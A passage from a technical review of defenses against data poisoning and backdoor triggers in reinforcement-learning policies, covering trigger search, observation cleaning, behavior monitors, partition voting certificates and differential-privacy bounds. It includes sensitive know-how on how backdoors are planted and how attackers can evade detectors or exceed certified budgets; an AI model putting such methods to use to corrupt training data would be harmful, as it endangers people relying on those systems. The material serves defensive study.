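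Time makes the search harder still. A trigger can be a sequence of movements of unknown length, and its effect may take many steps to appear. *PolicyCleanse* handles this for BackdooRL's two-player games by training an opponent to find the trigger:

1. Freeze the suspect policy and let the opponent act against it for a set number of steps. The opponent earns reward when the suspect loses it.
2. Make the opponent stand still for another 50 steps, and add up the suspect's rewards.
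3. If the suspect does unusually badly, treat the opponent's moves as a possible trigger and give the opponent a large reward.
4. Repeat the search from different random starting conditions, and count how often it finds a trigger.

To repair the policy, the developer trains it further on a mixture of normal games and games containing the discovered trigger. In tests, this method distinguished every backdoored agent from the clean ones, and the repaired agents won at least 3% more often than those repaired by an earlier method. But it needs a working environment and the suspect agent's rewards, and a developer with only logged data has neither. Finding a trigger that is a mark in a camera image would also require a different search.

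Fine-tuning on clean data avoids the search. Gong and colleagues trained their BAFFLE-poisoned policies on the clean records that the poison had replaced, for a tenth of the original training time, then showed them the trigger at every 20th step. Fine-tuning changed performance with the trigger by 3.4% on Hopper, 8.1% on HalfCheetah, −0.9% on Walker2d and 1.2% on Carla-Lane. The same trigger had cut performance by 17–39% before fine-tuning, so most of the damage remained. This is probably because the clean records never contain the trigger.

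### Replacing suspicious observations

Cleaning a deployed policy's observations can also protect it without changing its weights. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) do this in *Recover Triggered States* with a learned dynamics model. They first run the suspect policy in a trigger-free environment and record 50,000 transitions to train the model. At deployment, the model predicts each observation from the previous state and action. If the real observation is too far from the prediction, the policy receives the prediction instead.

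A small prediction error can still lead to a very different torque. Chen and colleagues therefore train the model to minimize two errors at once:

‖s − f(s₋, a₋)‖ + ‖a − π(f(s₋, a₋))‖

Here s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. The first term measures the error in the predicted state, and the second measures how much the policy's action would change if it acted on the prediction. They tested this on two Hopper policies with the trigger present for two steps in every 20:

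| Policy | No trigger | Trigger, no defense | State error only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 500,000 steps | 1,523 | 112 | 113 | 1,341 |
| Trained for 800,000 steps | 2,994 | 64 | 679 | 3,085 |

Both policies learned online, and no trigger lasted longer than two steps. BAFFLE's 20-step trigger would make the model predict each state from its own earlier predictions, so errors could build up. The defense would also miss a real physical change, such as the unusual starting pose that triggers the State Backdoor attack on robot arms, because the robot really is in that pose.

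### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, clean every observation without predicting it. Suppose two sensors on a robot always agree in clean data, so that readings such as (3, 3) and (−2, −2) all lie on a diagonal line. If a trigger changes (3, 3) to (4, 2), the defense replaces that reading with the nearest point on the line, which restores (3, 3). If a trigger changes (3, 3) to (4, 4), the reading is still on the line, so the defense leaves it unchanged.

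With many sensors, the line becomes a *subspace* E. The developer runs the suspect policy in a trigger-free environment, calculates how the observations vary together, and keeps the d directions with the most variation. The defense then projects each observation onto those directions before the policy sees it. If the trigger δ lies entirely outside E, the projection removes it exactly:

Proj_E(s + δ) = Proj_E(s) + Proj_E(δ) = Proj_E(s)

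Bharti and colleagues prove that, with enough clean samples and with high probability, the protected policy's loss compared with the best policy is at most

L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_d+1 + … + λ_D) + ε

D is the number of values in an observation. Each λ is the variance of clean data along one direction, and the sum covers the directions that the projection discards. L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change between similar states, and ε is the error from estimating E with limited data.

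The proof assumes that the policy is optimal without the trigger and changes smoothly, that clean observations rarely take extreme values, and that the trigger lies completely outside E. Even under these assumptions, the bound can be loose. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 no policy can lose more than 100. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01.

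Bharti and colleagues recovered normal performance in two Atari games, Boxing and Breakout. The trigger in Boxing was a byte of memory that is always zero in normal play, which is ideal for the defense. The trigger in Breakout was a small square in the corner of the image, and the defense needed tens of thousands of clean samples. Performance suffered when d, the dimension of the safe subspace onto which the defense projects states, was too small or too large.

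BAFFLE's triggers fit the assumption less well. Gong and colleagues applied the projection to 32 combinations of algorithm and task, with the trigger at every 20th step. The projection raised the return in 25 of them, often only slightly. On Hopper, cloning's return rose from 911 to 1,502, compared with 3,544 without the trigger, while IQL's fell from 2,691 to 2,655. On Carla-Lane, cloning recovered fully, and CQL and IQL regained over half of what they had lost. These results are roughly consistent with the theory, since the white square used as the trigger on Carla-Lane differs from normal images more than the median velocities used on Hopper differ from normal motion.

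*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on policies that manage mobile phone networks, using four attacks designed for online learning. When the triggers were built to lie outside E, the projection restored all the lost performance, which that design nearly guaranteed. When the triggers could alter the same signals that the policy relies on, the projection still worked for the attack whose trigger was 98.5% outside E by the paper's measure. It restored at most 22% of the lost performance for the other three, whose triggers were 36–67% outside.

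An *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress and reconstruct clean observations, achieved at least 94% recovery in all four cases. It can learn curved patterns that a flat subspace misses. The calibration data must be clean. When 10% of it was poisoned, the projection's recovery against one attack fell from 99.9% to zero because the trigger became part of the subspace treated as safe.

### Watching the policy's behavior

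Two defenses from 2026 look for unusual behavior instead of a particular kind of trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the probability p of each action with its mean μ and standard deviation σ in clean runs:

drift = ½ Σ [(p − μ)/σ]², summed over the actions

BehaviorGuard computes a drift score. If a policy usually moves left with probability 0.3, give or take 0.1, and suddenly does so with probability 0.9, that action alone adds 18 to the score. BehaviorGuard raises an alarm when the score exceeds 95% of the scores from clean runs. After five alarms in a row, it starts replacing about half of the policy's actions with the most common action at the same step of the clean runs.

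Yu and colleagues tested this defense on four Atari games, three competitive games and two cooperative algorithms. In Breakout, the trigger reduced the average return from 445 to 33, and the defense raised it to 518. In Seaquest, the defense raised the return from 141 to 1,656, almost the normal 1,663. Subspace projection did much worse in their tests and cut the Breakout return to 212 even without a trigger, perhaps because it discarded useful detail.

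BehaviorGuard chooses its replacement action by step number rather than by the current situation, which seems risky for a robot that meets different obstacles on each run. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the defense may need recalibration when conditions change. They did not test attackers who deliberately keep the drift low.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) detects suspicious steps but does not correct them. It fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to 20,000 recorded clean episodes. The uncertainty rises when the policy takes an action unlike those it took in similar clean situations. The model needs a complete episode, so at each step PolicyGuard attaches the endings of recorded clean episodes to the episode so far and combines the resulting uncertainties.

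Across seven games, a triggered step scored higher than a normal one about 86% of the time. Against a newer attack, PolicyGuard caught 75–80% of triggered steps in two Atari games and raised false alarms on about 10% of normal ones. At those rates, a 1,000-step episode with 20 triggered steps would produce about 15 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so stopping the robot at every alarm would be impractical.

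Guo and Huang also tested an attacker who knew the defense and chose harmful actions with normal uncertainty scores. In two games, the backdoor worked only when the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the data. Above that rate, the policy's normal performance dropped and its triggered actions became easier to detect.

Neither defense has published results on a policy poisoned only through an offline dataset. Both were tested on BackdooRL, where the attacker also runs the training. BehaviorGuard might miss BAFFLE's intermittent trigger, because one triggered step in every ten may never cause the five alarms in a row that BehaviorGuard requires. BehaviorGuard's single-agent formula also needs a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to Hopper's continuous torques.

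Both defenses also need clean runs of the policy, as do subspace projection and the learned dynamics model. A robotics firm can collect these runs in a closed test area, but a hospital working only from old records has no safe way to do so.

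## What do partitioning and voting guarantee?

The defenses described so far may fail against an attacker who designs around them. A *certificate* is a proven bound that holds for every attack up to a stated size, including new ones. One way to get one is to train many models on separate parts of the data and have them vote, so that a few false records can affect only a few votes.

### One record, one part

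Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method for image classifiers:

1. Calculate a whole number, or hash, from each training record, and divide it by the number of parts k. The remainder gives the record's part. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values, so with 50 parts an image whose pixels add up to 1,000,007 goes into part 7.
2. Train one model on each part, independently of the others.
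3. Show a new image to every model and choose the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

The hash must depend only on the record itself. If a developer assigned records to 50 parts in rotation, one extra record at the top would move every later record to a different part, and all 50 models could change. With a hash, adding or deleting a record changes only one part. Altering a record is equivalent to deleting the old version and adding a new one, so it can affect two parts.

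Training also has to be repeatable, because the proof requires a model to vote the same way after retraining if its part of the data has not changed. Neural networks normally start from random weights and read their data in random order, so retraining alone could change a vote. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records within each part and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part so that the models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

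The drawback is that each model is trained on very little data. The table shows results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of additions or deletions at which the vote is still provably correct for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
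|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A vote among k models can tolerate at most k/2 changes, so using more parts raises this limit. But it also weakens the models, and weaker models agree less often. A network can learn digits from 20 examples well enough for the extra parts to help. On the two harder datasets, the extra parts lowered both the accuracy and the certificate.

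### From images to trajectories

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to offline RL. It assigns each whole trajectory to one part and trains an ordinary offline policy, called a *subpolicy*, on each part. If it assigned transitions separately, a single corrupted episode of 1,000 steps could reach all 50 subpolicies. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the idea to graphs and similarly requires that each edge or label an attacker might alter go into exactly one part.

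The attacker in COPA can put anything at all into a trajectory. The poisoning size K is the number of trajectories added plus the number deleted, so replacing a trajectory counts as two. The *tolerable poisoning size* is the largest K for which a certificate still holds. Wu and colleagues certify two things:

- **The action in a state.** A policy trained on the poisoned data takes the same action there as one trained on the clean data.
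- **The reward over an episode.** The poisoned policy's total reward does not fall below a stated number.

### Fifty votes

Suppose 50 subpolicies vote in some state. Action A gets 34 votes, B gets 12, and the other four go to other actions. In the worst case, each part the attacker poisons moves one vote from A to B, which cuts A's lead by two.

| Parts changed | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
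| 0 | 34 | 12 |
| 10 | 24 | 22 |
| 11 | 23 | 23 |
| 12 | 22 | 24 |

Ten changed parts leave the choice intact. Eleven make a tie, and the result then depends on the fixed order of the actions. In general, the tolerable poisoning size is

K̄ = ⌊(n_A − n_B − t)/2⌋

where n_A and n_B are the vote counts, t is 1 if B wins ties and 0 if A does, and the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 10 if B wins ties and 11 if A does. Either way, the policy is safe against five replaced trajectories.

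Counting every replacement as two is sometimes too cautious. For the Atari games in their tests, Wu and colleagues calculate the hash from the pixels of a trajectory's frames. Editing only the rewards or actions doesn't change the hash, so the trajectory stays in the same part and the edit affects only one subpolicy. By the same arithmetic, ten such edits would not change the outcome of the vote.

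The definition counts changes from a clean dataset, which a developer may not have, but the theorem holds whichever dataset the count starts from. Suppose the policy trained on the available data has a tolerable size of ten in some state, and an attacker made at most ten changes to the original data. Then a policy trained on the original data would have taken the same action in that state, even if the state contains a trigger. This guarantee would not help against BAFFLE, because poisoning a random 10% of transitions alters almost every long trajectory.

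The vote count also assumes that one false trajectory lets an attacker control a subpolicy's vote. Most learners are probably harder to manipulate. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop this assumption for image classifiers by calculating how many false labels each model can withstand. If every model that voted for A needed at least three false labels to switch, changing 11 votes would take at least 33. On CIFAR-10, models trained on ten parts and analyzed this way tolerated up to 26.5% more false labels, for the median test image, than models trained on 1,000 parts and analyzed under the usual assumption. The method covers only false labels, and the main results apply to idealized, infinitely wide networks. A similar calculation for Q-learning would probably be much harder, because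 each value estimate depends on others.

### Pooling votes over several steps

An attacker doesn't need to change the action in every state. In the game Breakout, where a paddle has to return a ball, a wrong move matters most when the ball is about to arrive. Wu and colleagues use the term *bottleneck states* for states like this where the subpolicies also disagree, so that a few changed votes are enough. They propose two rules that borrow votes from the steps just before, in addition to the plain vote:

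- **Per state** counts only the votes for the current state.
- **Fixed window** adds up the votes over the last W states and takes the action with the highest total.
- **Dynamic window** tries every window up to a maximum length and uses the one in which the leading action's average lead per step is largest.

They illustrate the difference with six subpolicies and two actions. In the current state, three subpolicies vote for action 1 and three for action 2, and action 1 wins the tie. Changing one subpolicy can reverse the outcome, so the tolerable poisoning size under the per-state rule is zero.

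Over the last seven steps, however, action 1 has 36 votes and action 2 has six. Switching a subpolicy that always voted for action 1 to action 2 moves seven votes, which reduces action 1's lead by 14. After two such changes, action 1 still leads by 22 to 20, but a third would reverse the result. The tolerable size with a fixed seven-step window is therefore two.

The dynamic rule starts with an eight-step window, in which action 1 leads by 42 votes to 6. Changing two subpolicies reduces this to 26 to 22, an average lead of half a vote per step. It also makes the current state's vote 5 to 1 for action 2, a lead of four. The rule therefore switches to the one-step window and picks action 2, so its tolerable size is only one. Because the window depends on the votes, an attacker who changes votes can also change the window.

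To certify the fixed window in general, Wu and colleagues calculate how far each subpolicy i could swing the vote from A to B:

swing = (i's votes for A) + W − (i's votes for B)

They then add up the swings, largest first, until the total exceeds A's lead. A subpolicy that already voted for B at some steps has a smaller swing, so assuming the full 2W for every subpolicy would still give a valid certificate, but sometimes a smaller one.

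### Where pooling helps

Wu and colleagues tested the rules on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on Highway, a simple driving simulation. They trained the subpolicies with DQN, QR-DQN and C51. DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning, estimates the average return of each action, while QR-DQN and C51 estimate the whole distribution of returns. None of them adds the explicit pessimism of methods such as CQL.

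The table gives the tolerable poisoning size for an action when 50 subpolicies are used, averaged over the steps of 20 runs. The fixed window covered four steps, and the dynamic window covered up to five. The highest possible value is 25.

| Task | Algorithm | Per state | Fixed window | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Freeway | QR-DQN | 16.8 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
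| Freeway | C51 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| Breakout | DQN | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Breakout | QR-DQN | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Breakout | C51 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Highway | DQN | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Highway | QR-DQN | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Highway | C51 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Pooling helped on Freeway, though by less than one trajectory, because the right action there is nearly always "forward" and votes from the last few steps are good evidence about the current one. In Breakout the paddle often has to change direction, and in Highway the traffic changes quickly, so older votes often support an action that is no longer right. With DQN, the per-state rule changed its action at 56% of Highway steps, compared with 26% for the fixed window, which kept the car on actions it should have dropped.

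The task affected the averages far more than the algorithm did. Wu and colleagues write that QR-DQN and C51 consistently beat DQN, but these averages support the claim only for C51, and not in every case. The three algorithms are almost level on Freeway, and QR-DQN does worse than DQN on Highway under all three rules. The Highway averages also varied by one to two trajectories from run to run, which is as large as most of the gaps between algorithms.

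Splitting the dataset into 50 parts instead of 30 raised the tolerable poisoning size for DQN under the per-state rule from 9.9 to 16.8 on Freeway, from 1.1 to 2.1 on Breakout, and from 4.4 to 7.2 on Highway.

These sizes are tiny compared with the datasets. Freeway's log has 121,892 trajectories, so even the maximum possible for any state, 25, is about 0.02% of them. Breakout's log has 209,049 trajectories, and its average of about two changes allows for one replaced trajectory. Wu and colleagues point out that certificates for images can also be small, since the 20 changes on the traffic-sign data are about 0.05% of the training set.

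### A lower bound on the reward

A changed action may do no harm, so certifying actions doesn't show how much an attack could reduce the total reward. Wu and colleagues therefore follow every action that an attacker could induce and record the lowest total reward.

This requires the set of possible actions in each state for a given K. Under the per-state rule, an attacker can add at most K votes to an action a, and must take votes from every rival that would still beat it. Action a is possible only if

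Σ max(n_a′ − n_a − K + t, 0) ≤ K, summed over the rivals a′

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties against a, and 0 otherwise. In the example with 50 subpolicies, suppose that A loses all ties and that the four stray votes all went to an action C. With ten changes, only A is possible. B becomes possible at 11 and C at 15.

To check whether an attacker can make an action win, we have to compare it with every other action, not just the current leader. Suppose the votes are 10, 9 and 1, the attacker can change five votes, and the third action loses ties. Five changes can raise the third action to six votes, but it wins only if both rivals drop to five. That means taking five votes from the first and four from the second, which requires nine changes. A comparison with the leader alone would wrongly count the third action as a possible winner, and each action wrongly included adds branches to the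 search.

The search then builds a tree of possible episodes:

1. With K = 0, run the policy from its starting state. The reward it earns is the bound for clean data.
2. Raise K to the next value at which some state in the tree gains a possible action.
3. Follow each new action in the simulator to the end of the episode, branching again wherever more than one action is possible at that K.
4. Take the lowest total reward among all the episodes found so far as the bound for that K, then return to step 2.

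Suppose an episode has three steps worth one point each, and an attacker needs 11, 5 and 16 changes to alter the action at the first, second and third step. With up to K = 4 changes, the attacker can't alter any action, so the lower bound on total reward is 3. At K = 5, the attacker can alter the second action. If the new action causes a crash that earns nothing and ends the episode, the bound drops to 1. If altering the first action would also cause such a crash, the bound drops to 0 at K = 11. As long as rewards can't be negative, the search for the worst episode can abandon any branch that has already earned as much as the worst one found so far.

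### Why the search needs a simple environment

The tree works only if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state and reward, and if every episode starts from the same state. If a push sometimes makes a robot fall and sometimes doesn't, trying the action once in the simulator doesn't reveal the worst outcome. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating each action many times to collect the likely next states, which would give a bound that holds with high probability rather than certainty. The action certificate doesn't have this restriction, because it uses only the votes in the states that the policy visits.

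Both certificates need a fixed list of actions. Fifty subpolicies that output torques would almost never agree, because 0.50 and 0.51 would count as votes for different actions. The tree would also need a branch for every possible torque. Liu and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the vote with differential privacy, which adds noise during training.

Long episodes are a problem because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible actions at every step, a 30-step episode can unfold in about a billion ways and a 75-step episode in more than 10²². Wu and colleagues therefore certified rewards over 400 steps of the Atari game Freeway, 75 of Breakout, also an Atari game, and 30 of Highway. Thirty steps is a full Highway episode, but Atari episodes can last tens of thousands of steps.

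The short horizons leave little reward to certify in Freeway and Breakout. With 50 DQN subpolicies and the per-state rule, the unpoisoned reward was 4 points on Freeway, 2 on Breakout and 28.31 on Highway. A bound on Breakout can therefore show only whether an attacker could keep the player from scoring one or two early points, though the same policy averages about 60 points over 1,000 steps.

As K grew, the bounds held up best on Freeway. Both pooled rules beat the per-state rule there, but not on the other two tasks. QR-DQN and C51 had higher bounds than DQN in nearly every case, a clearer advantage than they showed for single actions. The dynamic window sometimes did worse than the fixed one. Wu and colleagues suspect either that attackers can manipulate which window it chooses or that its certificate is too loose.

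### Which certificates could be improved

A certificate is *tight* if no better one is possible from the votes alone. If the tolerable size is ten, for example, some set of 11 changes would alter the action for some learning algorithm. The algorithm in the proof memorizes states and picks the action with the highest recorded reward, so one trajectory with an enormous reward is enough to change a part's vote. Another algorithm, such as DQN, might withstand the same 11 changes.

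| Voting rule | Certified action | Possible actions for the reward search |
|---|---|---|
| Per state | Tight | Tight |
| Fixed window | Tight | Valid, but NP-complete to tighten |
| Dynamic window | Valid, tightness open | Valid, tightness open |

For the fixed window, the search uses a set that contains every possible action but may also contain some impossible ones, so the reward bound is correct but may be lower than necessary. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the smallest correct set is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They prove this by showing that a fast method would also quickly solve set cover, the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain every item on a list.

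They also present this as a sign of robustness, because it is equally hard in general for an attacker to work out whether K changes can force one particular action. This is weak protection in practice, because the result concerns the hardest cases and an attacker who will accept any wrong action can find the best attack quickly.

Even with a tight set of actions at every step, the reward bound can be too pessimistic. The search lets the attacker pick a new set of K parts at each step, while a real attacker poisons the data once and is limited to the same parts throughout. The worst episode in the tree may therefore require changing more than K parts in total.

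### What training on parts costs

Each subpolicy learns from a fiftieth of the data, so the combined policy might perform worse even without an attack. Wu and colleagues compared 50 DQN subpolicies with one DQN policy trained on the whole dataset. The scores are averages over 20 episodes, which lasted up to 1,000 steps in the games and up to 30 steps in Highway.

| Task | One policy, all data | Per state | Fixed window | Dynamic window |
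|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 22.5 |

Splitting the data lowered the score slightly on Freeway and not measurably on Highway. On Breakout the score fell from 97.6 to 60.3, but the single policy's scores varied so much (a standard deviation of 117) that 20 episodes can't establish the size of the drop. Voting reduced the standard deviation to 32. Most of the clear losses come from pooling. Compared with the per-state vote, the fixed window halved the score on Highway and cut it by three quarters on Breakout, without raising DQN's average certificate on either task.

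A certified action is also only as good as the clean policy's choice. If 45 of 50 subpolicies agree on a bad action, that action still gets a large certificate.

Partitioning and voting also require more computation. In the Atari tests, every subpolicy trained for as long as the single policy did, so 50 of them required about 50 times as much training. A few subpolicies on Freeway still failed to learn. With the dynamic rule, an episode took 79 seconds instead of 2.5 on Freeway and 108 seconds instead of 2 on Breakout. That is about a tenth of a second per step, which may be acceptable for a treatment recommendation but is too slow for a robot that has to correct its balance many times a second.

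## How well do the certificates hold up?

COPA, Wu and colleagues' voting method, can bound a policy's reward only if the actions come from a fixed list and the simulator always responds the same way. Liu and colleagues remove both restrictions by adding random noise during training, which limits how much a few false records can change the finished policy. Their mathematics comes from *differential privacy*, which researchers first developed to publish statistics without exposing any one person's data.

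### Noise that hides a record

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights step by step, using gradients calculated from small batches of records. One extreme record can produce a huge gradient and pull the weights a long way. Liu and colleagues make two changes to each step:

1. Shorten any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise level.

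One transition can then change the weights only slightly, and the noise helps hide even that change. To guard against false trajectories, the defense instead applies the limit and the noise to the whole update that each trajectory would cause. A developer has to choose between the two versions before training.

Let M be this training procedure, and let D and D̃ be a clean and a poisoned dataset that differ by at most r changes. The privacy guarantee is that, for any set S of policies,

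Pr[M(D̃) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

The same holds with D and D̃ swapped. ε limits how much the r changes can multiply a probability, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If 1% of clean training runs produce a policy that immediately falls over, then with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, at most 1.65% of poisoned runs will do so.

Because this limit applies to every possible outcome, it also limits the average reward:

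J(π̃) ≥ e^−ε × (J(π) − bδ)

J(π) is the average total reward of policies trained on the clean data, and J(π̃) is the average for the poisoned data. The formula assumes total rewards between 0 and b, and a longer version handles negative rewards. If clean policies average 80 out of a possible 100, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.607 × (80 − 1), or about 48. More changes mean a larger ε. In the simplest version of the argument, four times as many changes raise ε to 2, and the bound falls to about 11 even if δ stays the same.

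This derivation doesn't require discrete actions or a deterministic environment, so the bound also holds for continuous actions, such as torques, and for stochastic environments. Liu and colleagues demonstrated it on HalfCheetah with IQL.

The estimate of J(π) comes from 500 episodes, ten for each of 50 policies. Allowing for sampling error at 99.9% confidence means subtracting about 8.7% of b, which lowers the bound in the example from 48 to 43. The paper's formula adds this margin, presumably because of a misprint. The calculation assumes that the 500 results are independent, but episodes played by the same policy tend to be alike, so the true confidence is probably lower than 99.9%.

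Their certificate for single actions still needs a fixed list, because the 50 policies vote. Ignoring δ, action A stays ahead of B if

e^−ε × (A's share of the vote) > e^ε × (B's share)

Fifty votes only estimate these shares. If all 50 policies choose A in a game with three actions, the statistics support a share of at least 85% for A and at most 15% for any other action. The certificate then holds for ε up to about 0.87. Since the vote is already unanimous, raising that limit would require training more policies.

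### What the noise costs

The table gives the average reward without poisoning and, in brackets, the average number of trajectory changes an action can tolerate. The three noise levels are σ = 1, 2 and 3 for Freeway and 1, 1.5 and 2 for Breakout. The COPA column shows Liu and colleagues' own run of the per-state vote with 50 parts.

| Game and algorithm | No noise | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise | COPA |
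|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 (32.6) | 16.6 (58.7) | 16.0 (102.4) | 16.4 (10.1) |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 (22.1) | 15.3 (37.8) | 15.1 (49.7) | 16.4 (9.7) |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 (3.2) | 320.8 (7.6) | 268.4 (16.9) | 325.7 (6.6) |
| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 (3.9) | 270.4 (9.3) | 102.7 (21.7) | 330.1 (6.3) |

C51 on Breakout loses 74% of its reward at the highest noise level, yet it has the largest certificate of any Breakout policy. On HalfCheetah, average reward falls less, from 96.5 to 83.4 at σ = 3.

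### The 900-fold improvement

Liu and colleagues report that, with their method, a policy on Freeway can tolerate poisoning of 7.17% of trajectories before its certified reward falls by half. The figure for COPA is 0.008%, about 900 times smaller.

The two Freeway percentages, 7.17% and COPA's 0.008%, can't refer to the same dataset. Liu and colleagues' log has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory. Wu and colleagues' original log has 121,892, and 0.008% of that is about ten, so the COPA figure almost certainly comes from the original log. Since 7.17% of 976 is 70, the improvement is about sevenfold when measured in trajectories. For Breakout, the same conversion turns 2.05% and 0.0075% into about 75 and 16 trajectories.

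The certificates also guarantee different things. COPA bounds, with certainty, the reward of a single repeatable Freeway episode of 400 steps, in which the player can score at most five points. Liu and colleagues bound the average reward over full episodes of 2,000 steps, at a stated confidence level. They also count a replaced trajectory as one change, while COPA counts it as two, so the ratio is closer to 14 than to seven for an attacker who replaces trajectories.

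The action certificates in the table are a fairer comparison because both methods trained on the same log. With DQN on Freeway at medium noise, the clean rewards are almost equal (16.6 and 16.4), but the average number of changes tolerated is 58.7 with noise and 10.1 with voting. On Breakout, the advantage of noise nearly disappears. DQN tolerates 7.6 changes with noise and 6.6 with voting, and C51 tolerates three more changes with noise but its reward is 60 points lower.

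Liu and colleagues also describe their certificates as about five times larger than COPA's, based on the best state in each game. For DQN on Breakout, their method certifies 99 changes and COPA certifies 25. But any vote among 50 parts can certify at most 25 changes, so COPA had already reached its maximum there.

The small log may have put COPA at a disadvantage on Freeway. Each of the log's 50 parts held about 20 trajectories, compared with about 2,400 in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where the average tolerable poisoning size was 16.8. On Breakout, the average rose from 2.1 in the original experiments to 6.6 here, so the amount of data can't be the only difference.

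All of these results for noisy training rely on a refinement called Rényi differential privacy, which keeps a tighter account of the privacy lost over thousands of training steps. Its reward bound simplifies to

J(π̃) ≥ e^−ε × J(π) × (J(π)/b)^(1/(α − 1))

where α is a number above 1 that the developer can vary to get the best bound. With the plain (ε, δ) guarantee, the average tolerable size for DQN on Freeway at medium noise drops from 58.7 trajectories to 0.7. On Breakout it never exceeds 0.1, far below COPA's 6.6.

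### Certified and measured rewards

Liu and colleagues also attacked HalfCheetah policies trained at σ = 2, whose average reward on clean data was 87.0. They altered the rewards in some trajectories and compared the results with the certified minimum.

| Trajectories altered | Random rewards | Reversed rewards | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

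The measured rewards are well above the minimum, as they should be. But these attacks change only rewards and aren't designed to exploit the defense, so they don't show how close a determined attacker could get to the bound. There is also no undefended policy for comparison. In tests by Xu, Gumaste and Singh, reversing a random 30% of rewards lowered ordinary IQL's score by less than one point on another HalfCheetah log. The noise may improve the guarantee while making the policy more sensitive to this particular attack.

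### What a certificate leaves out

Both reward bounds assume a clean test environment. A backdoored policy earns its normal reward there, so it can satisfy the bound and still fail when the trigger appears. Action certificates have a similar gap, because each one covers a single state and ordinary test runs never reach the states that contain the trigger. A developer could instead compute the certificate while the policy runs and treat a narrow vote as a warning. COPA allows this in principle, because the votes are available at every step.

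The definitions also start from a clean dataset, but a developer can calculate a voting certificate from a poisoned one too. The privacy inequality works in reverse, but it then limits how well policies trained on clean data could have scored. Suppose policies trained on a suspect log average 50 out of 100, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. Clean data could have produced an average of at most e^0.5 × 50 + 1, or about 83, so poison may have lowered the average by up to 33 points. The developer has to run the policies to measure the 50, which a hospital with only old records can't safely do.

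Neither method offers any guarantee against an attacker who exceeds the budget. Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust COPA blindly if an attacker could change many trajectories or alter the training algorithm. Edits scattered through a log use up the budget especially fast. Liu and colleagues found that, for the same certified reward, their method tolerates about ten times as many changed transitions as changed trajectories. A HalfCheetah trajectory has 1,000 transitions, so the transition guarantee covers a share of the log about 100 times smaller. By that ratio, the bound of 48.8 would cover roughly 2,000 scattered transitions, or 0.1% of the log, while BAFFLE alters 10%.

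Even within the budget, the certified reward may be too low to be useful. A robot could work perfectly in half its episodes, fail completely in the rest, and still meet a guaranteed average of half the normal reward. At 20% poisoning, the guarantee for HalfCheetah is only 27% of its normal reward.

### How much poison could any defense tolerate?

Small certificates may partly reflect a limit on all defenses. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose such a limit for classification in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defense can tolerate more than about N/n changes to a training set of N examples. With N = 50,000 and n = 100, that is about 500 changes, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that if one in every 100 examples is false, a sample of 100, just enough to learn from,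 will contain one false example on average.

The conjecture has been proved for three simplified problems: matching groups of inputs to labels, memorizing unrelated inputs, and separating classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. A more general argument also supports it. If two possible data distributions call for different answers but differ by only d = 0.01, measured as the largest gap in the probability they give to any event, a learner needs on the order of 1/d = 100 examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing an average of dN of the N training examples, or 1% of the data.

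If the conjecture is true, partitioning and voting is already close to the best possible defense. A developer can divide 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and train a model on each. An attacker must then corrupt about 250 parts to overturn a unanimous vote. More parts would raise that number, but each model would have fewer than the 100 examples it needs.

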